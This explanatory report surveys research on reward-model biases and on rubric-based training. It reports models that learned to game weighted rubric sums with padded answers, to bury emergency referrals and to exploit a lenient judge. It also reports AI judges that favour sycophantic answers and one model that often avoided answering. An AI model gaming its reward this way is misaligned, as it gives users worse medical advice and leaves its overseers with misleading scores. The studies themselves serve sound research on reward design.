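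People chose the longer version in 33.7 per cent of pairs, but the reward models scored it higher in 60.1 per cent. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9 per cent of pairs, and the reward models scored it higher in 47.5 per cent. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. A model that favoured jargon at random in 47.5 per cent of pairs would disagree on about 49 per cent, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting when people would prefer jargon.

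Structure was different because people liked the more structured version about as often as the reward models did, which was in 89.5 per cent of pairs for the models. The models disagreed with people on only about 15 per cent of pairs.

On sycophancy, the AI judges did worse than the reward models. The judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority on about 41 per cent of pairs.

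Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes. The agreement figures for length imply that the three voters were unanimous on only about one pair in six, so even a perfect reward model would often contradict the majority. The overall rates are more reliable, because random votes would have put people near 50 per cent, and the actual figure was 33.7. A weakness of the vagueness result is that three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was testing, did the labelling because the questions needed expertise. The four reward models also learned from the same dataset, Skywork, so their errors aren't four independent pieces of evidence.

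### Labels or model?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 of Skywork's training pairs. The label favoured the answer structured as a list in 65.5 per cent of pairs where only one answer was, and the answer with jargon in 54.4 per cent of pairs where only one used it. They conclude that reward models pick up such imbalances and exaggerate them.

The figures for jargon support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The reward models favoured jargon in 47.5 per cent of the rewritten pairs, less often than the labels did. People favoured jargon in 54.4 per cent of ordinary pairs, but in only 20.9 per cent of pairs where it was the main difference. This is probably because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, which people want.

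Reward models scored the more structured answer higher much more often than the labels favoured it, but they may still have learned the strength of the preference correctly. Suppose people choose a list 65.5 per cent of the time when nothing else differs. The Bradley-Terry model converts this into a reward gap of 0.64. A reward model that learned this gap perfectly would score the list higher in every such pair, so its rate would be 100 per cent. Training a chatbot on that reward would still be a problem, because it would push every answer towards lists even though about a third of the choices went the other way.

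Training labels explain less about length. The paper reports no imbalance in favour of longer answers, and finds that length correlated with people's choices about as strongly in the training data as in the rewritten pairs. The Skywork data also cannot explain the AI judges' preference for sycophancy, because their developers trained them on other data.

### A repair that only pushes down

To repair the reward models, the researchers trained them further on new pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given quality, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner as the preferred answer. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each quality, in some cases with extra examples from Chatbot Arena. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

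| Quality | Change in how often models favour it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

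Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. A version that treated length, jargon and vagueness together brought the rate for jargon down to about 23 per cent, close to the human rate of 20.9 per cent, using only 500 new pairs for each quality. Most of the fault therefore lay in the data, since the networks could evidently represent people's view of jargon once the data separated it from other things.

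But in every new pair, the answer with the added quality loses. A reward model can learn from these pairs to value the quality less, but not how much of it is right. That may be enough for vagueness, since few readers want any. People do like structure, however, and training on the new pairs made the models choose the more structured answer less often than people do, which may have increased disagreement between them.

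### People reward length too

People do favour length in ordinary answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 29,347 PRISM answers from 21 language models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote each one, its position on the screen and eleven other text features.

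Of the twelve features, length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Participants also saw longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. When they later compared two answers from the same model, the association with length was smaller, at 1.84 points.

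*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges in medicine, found a similar pattern. In one dataset, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings. In another, the rise was 1.66 places for two-turn conversations and 3.00 for six-turn ones.

These findings don't contradict the 33.7 per cent in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because GPT-4o was told to add length and nothing else, whereas a longer answer in PRISM usually contains more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make this distinction for AI judges in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split an answer's chance of winning into "desirability", which includes correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which depends on length. Their experiments suggest that length affects the judges' choices by changing the amount of information. They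 propose comparing answers of similar length, which removes the advantage of padding but also some of the credit for thoroughness.

People also differ in how much length they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that participants' average weight on length is 0.23, and that lasting differences between participants have a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9 per cent of people prefer shorter answers even at PRISM's modest lengths. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight. A single reward model for everyone learns roughly the average weight, so it will be wrong for people who prefer shorter answers, however accurate the labels are.

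### Making the weaker memo longer

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of experts' preference for better work is really a preference for longer work. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 66.9 per cent of comparisons, but it was also the longer document in 99.3 per cent of comparisons.

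The researchers then reversed the lengths. They kept each "excellent" document and generated a new version of the weaker one that exceeded it by the original gap in word count. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 comparisons with the new versions. They had preferred the excellent document in 70.3 per cent of comparisons when it was longer, but chose it in only 43.7 per cent when it was shorter.

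To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues assume that length helped the excellent document before the reversal as much as it hurt it afterwards:

rate before = 50 + Q + L

rate after = 50 + Q − L

L is the part of the preference associated with length and Q is the rest, both in percentage points. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66 per cent of the original 20.3-point advantage. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 44 to 94 per cent.

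The equations also assume that length has constant returns. If returns diminish, going from 2,000 to 3,000 words helps less than going from 1,000 to 2,000, so L was larger before the reversal than after it. Length would then account for more than 66 per cent of the original advantage.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preferring the longer documents needn't be a bias. Good legal work often covers more exceptions and details, and the lengthened documents may have contained more useful analysis. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of substance, but it does show that even experienced lawyers can produce labels favouring the longer, supposedly weaker document. A reward model that learned to favour length from such labels would be reproducing them correctly.

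### Two levels give a slope

None of these studies can show where more length stops helping. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares two levels of each quality, so it can show which level people prefer, but not which amount is best. If readers like three bullet points best, a comparison of none with three would correctly find that they prefer more bullet points, and a comparison of three with twenty would correctly find that they prefer fewer.

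The PRISM analysis covers answers of many lengths but summarises the effect of length in one coefficient on the logarithm of the word count. Each doubling of length therefore adds the same number of points. This assumes diminishing returns and rules out a length beyond which scores fall, so the formula gives a 10,000-word answer a higher score than a 1,000-word one.

Two studies compare the preferences of people and AI judges across several answer lengths, but neither varies length alone. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which covers answers in many languages, plots how often the longer of two answers won for different gaps in length. Both people and AI judges slightly favoured the longer answer, people a little more so. The preference grew with the gap up to 100 words, then shrank. The study suggests that the longest answers may have contained gibberish, which could explain the drop. The plot also combines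 pairs with the same gap, such as 50 against 150 words and 200 against 300, so it can't show which length people like best.

*DeepRepoQA* (2026) groups answers to questions about computer code by length and compares AI judges' scores with people's. The AI judges were stricter than people by 4.85 points for answers under 100 words, 1.16 points for 100 to 300 words and 3.06 points for longer ones. The gap was smallest for the middle group, but it should have been smallest for the longest answers if the judges had kept rewarding length after people stopped. Length explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in the gap.

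The best evidence of a turning point concerns friendliness. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the language model Llama 3.1 70B by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants had short conversations with it every weekday for four weeks.

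People found the moderately warm versions the most engaging and likeable, and the warmest version less so, which means warmth had a satiation point. A study that compared only cold with warm versions would have found the warm ones 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but would have missed that engagement peaked at moderate warmth.

The advantage also shrank with repetition, from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the brief ratings typically used in AI training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. A reward model trained on ratings from first conversations would learn the 11-point advantage.

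In this study, only people rated how appealing the five versions were. To test whether reward models learn when more of a quality stops helping, a researcher could score answers from the same five versions with a reward model and check whether its scores peak at the same version as the human ratings. The same design would work for length, lists or jargon if people and the model both scored at least three levels of each. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

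### Scoring closeness to an ideal

Another approach is to build the turning point into the reward. In the 1950s, the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that people judge an option by how close it is to an ideal. For one quality x with an ideal level d, a simple version is

reward = −β(x − d)²

where β is positive and sets how quickly reward falls away from the ideal. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) adds up squared distances of this kind over several attributes to simulate people's choices. That makes the model additive, so it can represent satiation points but not complements.

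Suppose that reward falls by β times the squared distance from an ideal number of examples. If 73 per cent of raters prefer an explanation with three examples to one with a single example, the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model is 1. This gap fits an ideal of three examples with β = 1/4, but also an ideal of ten with β = 1/32. If raters are also evenly split between three examples and five, the ideal must be four and β must be 1/8. The model then predicts that 88 per cent of raters would prefer four examples to eight. A third level is therefore enough to locate the peak, provided that the curve has this shape.

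*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to reward models. A small neural network takes an existing model's numerical representation of a prompt and answer and maps it to a point in a new space. Each user has an ideal point in that space, and answers closer to it get a higher reward. To reduce the data needed, the method makes each user's ideal point a weighted average of a few shared prototypes.

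On human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 59.3 to 59.7 per cent of choices by people in its training data, and about 59 per cent of choices by new people. A method built on a language model with 6 billion parameters predicted 61.7 and 60.7 per cent. PAL came close with a much smaller model, training only 594,000 parameters on top of a sentence encoder with about 105 million. Using five or ten prototypes instead of one made almost no difference. Chen, Rege and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, whose creators kept only raters who agreed with the researchers' own answers. The project page for *PAL* reports larger gains on a text task, with accuracy 1.7 per cent higher for people in the training data and 36 per cent higher for new people.

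These results concern differences between people and don't show that PAL learns when more of a quality stops helping. Its ideal is a point in a learned space, not a number of words or examples, and the network that maps answers into that space could place longer answers ever closer to the ideal. Any reward with an upper limit can be expressed as closeness to an ideal point if the network puts better answers nearer. An ideal-point model guarantees that reward peaks at some length only if the designer makes length one of the dimensions.

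In some versions, the reward has no peak. The version of PAL in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) calculates the reward by multiplying each coordinate of the answer by the matching coordinate of the ideal and adding the results. This ranks answers by their closeness to the ideal if all points are the same distance from the origin, but the formula doesn't include that restriction. Without it, the reward is linear, so an answer twice as far from the origin in the ideal's direction gets twice the reward.

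*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out that PAL can't represent a user whose ideal lies outside the range its prototypes span. If length were the only dimension and the prototypes had ideals of 100 and 400 words, no weighted average of them could describe someone who wants 800. A second version of PAL lets the ideal depend on the prompt, which suits length better than a fixed ideal does, because a question about a capital city needs fewer words than one about a contract. In PRISM, people also gave length more weight when their own prompts were longer.

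## What happens when a language model is trained on a sum of criteria?

A reward model has to learn from people's choices how much weight to give each quality of an answer, whereas a rubric states the weights. In 2026, two groups of researchers found that training language models on weighted sums of rubric criteria led them to give medical answers that met more of the criteria but were worse overall. The groups disagree about the cause.

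### How rubric training works

In the weighted-sum version that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. During training, the language model writes 16 answers to the same question and the judge scores each one. The training algorithm then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

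Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, training raised scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, relative to training on a judge's mark out of ten without a rubric. Training on the weighted sum also improved on the untrained model, but they warn that fixed weights can be brittle. HealthBench's own score is also a weighted sum, so a good result there can't show whether adding up criteria is a mistake.

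### Making up for a missed essential

One rubric in their dataset accompanies a question about a man with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula puts his requirement at 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but giving that much quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 over the first four hours. Recommending this dose is an essential criterion, with a weight of 1.0. Using the patient's body weight and blood values in the explanation has a weight of 0.7, and mentioning that his condition is severe has a weight of 0.3. An answer can therefore omit the safe dose and make up the lost 1.0 by meeting these two lesser criteria.

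When criteria are summed, a gain on one can make up for a loss on another, at a rate fixed by the weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that training will tend to exploit this, much as the bread company's program bought only the good with the most weight per dollar. For a language model, the difficulty of satisfying a criterion corresponds to the price of a good. Deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance takes clinical judgement that a small model doesn't reliably have, while a reminder to drink water takes almost none. If both have the same weight, adding reminders is the easier way to raise the reward.

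### Higher coverage, worse medical advice

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical questions whose rubrics had about 30 criteria each. They scored the results out of 100 on two measures. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, the same kind of score that training maximises. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria that practising physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These criteria check whether the answer gets the main decision right for the person asking, for example by stating clearly that they need emergency care.

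Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With a model twice as large, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers retrained the smaller model and tested it along the way, appropriateness had dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 after only 50 of the 300 steps.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury a referral to emergency care in wordy text. Two AI judges also compared the two models' answers without seeing any rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, one judge preferred the untrained model's medical answers 66 per cent of the time and the other 94 per cent.

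### Scoring criteria in groups

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, keeps what the criteria ask for and changes how they combine. Before training starts, an AI model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it:

reward = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + Wₖgₖ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ)

Here k is the number of groups, Wⱼ is the total weight of the criteria in group j, and gⱼ is the product of their verdicts, which is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group and 0 otherwise.

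Suppose a parent writes that their eight-week-old baby has a fever, and the rubric has four criteria with these invented weights:

| Group | Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Says a doctor must see the baby now | 3 | Met | Missed |
| Urgency | Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | 3 | Met | Met |
| Home care | Advises frequent feeds | 2 | Missed | Met |
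| Home care | Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | Missed | Met |
| | **Reward from the sum** | | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| | **Reward from the groups** | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Answer B leaves out the advice the parent most needs. It still ranks first under the sum, because the two home-care criteria are worth 4 points and the missing advice is worth only 3. When the criteria are grouped, an answer without that advice also loses the credit for the danger signs, so answer A ranks first.

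The two formulas also give a model different incentives during training. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i. Under the sum, expected reward rises with pᵢ at a constant rate, which is the criterion's share of the total weight. Under the grouped formula, if the model meets each criterion independently of the others, the rate is

(weight of the group / total weight) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

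For the advice to see a doctor, the rate under the sum is always 0.3. The grouped rate is 0.54 if the model lists the danger signs in 90 per cent of its answers, but 0.06 if it lists them in 10 per cent. Criteria in the same group are therefore complements, like a left and a right shoe, and meeting only some of them brings little reward.

The group scores are still added together, so one group can make up for another. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted 32 criteria into four groups with a total weight of 233. Recognising the emergency has a weight of 59, half the 118 given to discussing possible causes. An answer that fails only the emergency group still receives 75 per cent of the reward.

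Grouping also can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, such as recommending a risky and unnecessary test. Each group's description therefore ends with a failure clause, which states what makes an answer fail the group whatever else it contains. In the car accident example, an answer fails the group on possible causes if it offers only harmless explanations or states a definite diagnosis. In practice, the judge reads each group's description and returns one verdict, and no program multiplies separate verdicts.

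### Testing the rewards before training

If compensation causes the harm, the bad incentive should be visible in the reward itself. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, edited each answer in several ways, and recorded how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. In the table, "plain groups" means the original criteria, grouped with their wording unchanged and without failure clauses.

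| Edit | Sum | Plain groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the criteria are summed, naming an item raises the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowers it by less than a point, about as much as harmless rewording changes it. A model can therefore increase its reward by naming an item and dropping the recommendation. Plain groups remove the reward for naming items, and the failure clauses penalize the unnecessary test.

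However, neither version heavily penalizes deleting the key recommendation, which is the fault that grouping should penalize most. A likely reason is that many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group. Fragments of a failed group earn no credit, so removing them doesn't lower the score.

### Changing the formula but not the criteria

The researchers then trained the 4B model with many variations of the reward. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

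| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Plain groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
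| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The rows for plain groups and the overall mark are the most informative because both use the original criteria word for word. Plain groups recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the sum had lost, and the overall mark recovered 10.7. Both also helped the larger model. These gains show that the formula caused part of the harm.

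The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, ignored duplicates and formatting, and subtracted points for unnecessary tests, but appropriateness did not change. Any weighted sum has a fixed exchange rate between criteria, and changing the weights does not make the easy criteria harder to meet. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that weighting criteria by importance hardly affected HealthBench scores.

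Length could still have done harm, even though halving the maximum made answers 42 per cent shorter. The shortened answers averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the length of the untrained model's. But length doesn't explain the difference between the formulas, because ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters and scored almost ten points higher than the shortened ones.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to matter either, since giving each group a mark from 0 to 3 worked as well. None of the successful formulas gives any criterion a separate reward. Strict rules can even slow learning. With a single group, all eight answers to a question received the same reward about two-thirds of the time, which left the training algorithm nothing to compare. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* likewise found that a strict rule, which cancels a criterion's credit when its prerequisite fails,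 did slightly worse than a flat sum.

The strength of the optimisation also affects the results. In one test, the researchers penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. When the model was trained on the sum, a strong penalty kept appropriateness at 49.3 but limited coverage to 28.4. With a weaker penalty, the model scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage when trained on the sum, compared with 48.0 and 30.5 when trained with ProRubric.

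In another test, they trained a model to imitate a published set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Its coverage was about as high as ProRubric's, and its appropriateness was 66.3, well above the untrained model's. Choosing the best of six answers optimises for the rubric much less than hundreds of rounds of training do, so this fits the earlier theoretical result that limited optimisation of an imperfect objective can help. But the small model may instead have improved because the imitated answers were better than any it could have written itself. It also lost 5.7 points on medical exam questions, where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

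### How much better is the repaired model?

ProRubric's 36.8 is a clear improvement on 26.0 but remains far below the untrained model's 54.1. Part of the reason is that adding material still raises the score when it completes another group. The untrained model does better on this measure, but its cautious answers meet few of the detailed criteria. When two AI judges compared the repaired and untrained models' medical answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 33 per cent of the pairs with a clear winner and the other in 80 per cent.

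No physician graded the trained models' answers. On HealthBench's validation data, the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). It did worst on the criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

The size of the collapse also depends heavily on the judge. The sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, but by only 8.2 points when the judge came from the same family as the one used in training. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the untrained model 33.7, the sum 14.4, plain groups 22.4 and ProRubric 20.3. The sum did harm and grouping helped under all three judges, but the third judge's scores don't favor ProRubric over plain groups.

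The disagreement between judges may be a result of training. Before training, on 27.5 per cent of the physicians' criteria, the judge from the training family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training on the sum, it did so on about 45 per cent. The model may have learned to write answers that a judge from the training family marks too generously.

### Faults that no criterion mentions

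Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had reported the same reversal four months earlier in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a weighted sum of criteria, using medical and science questions, and had a panel of three stronger AI judges check its answers.

Errors by the training judge explained part of the problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65 per cent by the end. The most common error, in about a third of cases, was giving credit when the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

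But the answers got worse even with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of medical questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual accuracy fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics left important faults unstated. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what each one checks, and found that those rewarding the inclusion of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Criteria that rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6 per cent. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it might mislead or ramble. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6 to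 42.5 per cent, while the share for avoidance criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational, and they ran each training set-up only once.

### Missing criteria or the wrong formula?

Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the formula, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. A rubric that mostly rewards inclusion would produce long answers partly because a sum gives separate credit for each inclusion. The tests that kept the criteria unchanged show that the formula matters, but not that it is the whole problem.

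*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also contains a good test of the rival explanation, in an appendix. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They gave it the average weight of a ProRubric group, which is far more than an ordinary criterion has. Appropriateness rose under both formulas:

| Formula | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
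|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

With the plain sum, this one criterion recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. The bundle test also applies to the two repairs. The scores with both repairs and with neither, 43.1 and 26.0, total 69.1, while the scores with each repair alone, 36.8 and 34.2, total 71.0. These totals are close, so the repairs are nearly independent, and each seems to fix a mostly different part of the problem.

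A designer could probably achieve less than the 8.2 points, because the added criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria that measure success, and a designer can't write a criterion against a fault they haven't anticipated. ProRubric's failure clauses also add new content to the rubric, so the clearest evidence about the formula comes from plain groups and the overall mark. On these figures, the formula accounts for roughly a third of the lost appropriateness, and a missing criterion accounts for up to a similar share. With both repairs, the model still scores 11 points lower than it did at the start.

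Better criteria can help without a new formula. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a plain average but repairs the rubrics before training. In each round, one AI model tries to write a poor answer that earns full marks, and another revises the rubric to catch the answer's fault. In one example, the original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so it misses the error when the answer also places Paris in Asia. Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 tests. The rival methods differed in their rubrics rather than in how they combined the verdicts, so the study doesn't show whether grouping would have improved the results further.

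### Why writing improved

Training on a sum does more damage in some subjects than in others. ProRubric compares subjects using a more general measure of appropriateness, whose four criteria include answering the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. It trains a separate model for each subject.

| Subject | Change under the sum | Change under ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
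| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The writing result is a serious exception to any claim that sums make answers worse. Judges without a rubric also preferred the trained model's writing, in at least 98 per cent of pairs with a clear winner. ProRubric did better still, but for writing, training on the plain sum was better than leaving the model untrained.

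Part of the pattern depends on what satisfies the criteria. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine but only 1.3 in writing, too little to distinguish from zero. It did not raise the reward in science, because the criteria there require things like a particular derivation. The science model had to add real content instead, which made its answers more complete but less focused. Of the two judges without a rubric, one preferred the trained model's science answers almost every time, and the other preferred the untrained model's 90 per cent of the time. Whether the answers got worse depends on how much a reader values completeness.

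Science is also the subject where changing only the formula helped least. Plain groups and a single overall mark each recovered at most about 3 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria. The science rubrics are also shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria per question instead of about 30, and include some negative weights. With only four subjects, the researchers could not tell whether the task or the structure of its rubric caused the difference, and they have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

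## Which non-additive rewards have been tried, and do they work?

ProRubric's grouping is one of several rules that researchers have tried in place of a weighted sum. Suppose a judge scores two medical answers out of 10 for accuracy and for safety. Answer A gets 9 for accuracy and 3 for safety, and answer B gets 6 and 5.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 11 | A |
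| Sum of logarithms | 3.30 | 3.40 | B |
| Lowest score | 3 | 5 | B |
| Sum, but 0 if any score is below 4 | 0 | 11 | B |

All three alternatives stop A's accuracy from making up for its poor safety. As training rewards in published tests, rules that bend or soften the sum have mostly done better than a plain sum, while vetoes and lowest-score rules have often done worse.

### Curving each score

Economists often assume that utility meets the Inada conditions. Marginal utility is always positive and always falling, it approaches zero as the quantity becomes very large, and it grows without limit as the quantity approaches zero. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, gave rewards a similar shape. Their transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty factor β and a third parameter that sets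 how quickly returns diminish. In the version that worked best, a score r becomes

ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ

β(r − τ) if it is not

with τ = 0 and β = 2. Raising a score from −2 to −1 then adds 2 to the reward, raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.69, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds 0.22. Despite its name, the transformation doesn't meet the last Inada condition, because marginal reward below the threshold is a constant 2.

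The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They transformed the harmlessness score before adding it to the unchanged helpfulness score. A larger model compared the trained model's answers with those of a control model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, the new model won about 34 per cent of comparisons, lost about 11 per cent and tied the rest, so it won 75 per cent when ties are excluded. On helpfulness, it won 52 per cent, also excluding ties.

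They also tested each half of the transformation separately. In the table, "wins" are shares of decided comparisons against the plain sum.

| Transformation of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and diminishing returns | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Penalty only | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |
| Diminishing returns only | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |

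The penalty seems to account for most of the benefit. If a tie counts as half a win, the penalty alone has an average win rate of 58 per cent over the two measures, slightly more than the 56.5 per cent for the full transformation. Diminishing returns alone produced a model that often avoided answering. This is hard to explain, because flattening the top of the harmlessness score should weaken the incentive for extra caution.

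One reason for doubt is that the reported margins of error, about one percentage point, are roughly what random sampling of 2,000 test prompts would produce, so they probably don't include differences between training runs. The control model was also easy to beat. When a user asked how to check a surge protector, its reply included a statement that it didn't understand the question, an expression of hope that this had helped, and a medical disclaimer.

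Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a different curve from the Bradley-Terry model. They call an answer "good" if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of that is σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the reference answer's reward. The transformed reward is the logarithm of this chance:

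log σ(r − r_ref)

The transformed reward has a slope of nearly 1 for answers far worse than the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and 0.05 for answers three points better. Suppose raters would prefer one answer to the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. Few readers would notice the difference between the two answers. But if the penalty for moving away from the original model has a strength of 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about ten. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01.

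The curve needs a reference suited to each prompt because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so a reward of zero can mean an excellent answer to one question and a poor answer to another. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used the rewards for refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the rewards that the model's own answers to each prompt already received. If the reference is too low, the curve flattens before the answers are good, and if it is too high, the curve is almost straight and has little effect. When they used zero for every prompt, the results were worse than with no transformation.

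In tests on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed reward with proper references beat the raw reward at every penalty strength tried. It also made the model less likely to format answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged.

### Why adding logarithms ranks like multiplying

Wang and colleagues combine several qualities by adding the transformed rewards. Because log a + log b = log(ab), the sum is the logarithm of the product of the chances that an answer is good on each quality. If raters judge each quality independently, that product is the chance that the answer is good on all of them.

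An answer with a 90 per cent chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90 per cent chance on harmlessness has the same total raw reward as an answer with chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Both totals are about 4.4 points above the references. But the chance of being good on both counts is 81 per cent for the first answer and 45 per cent for the second.

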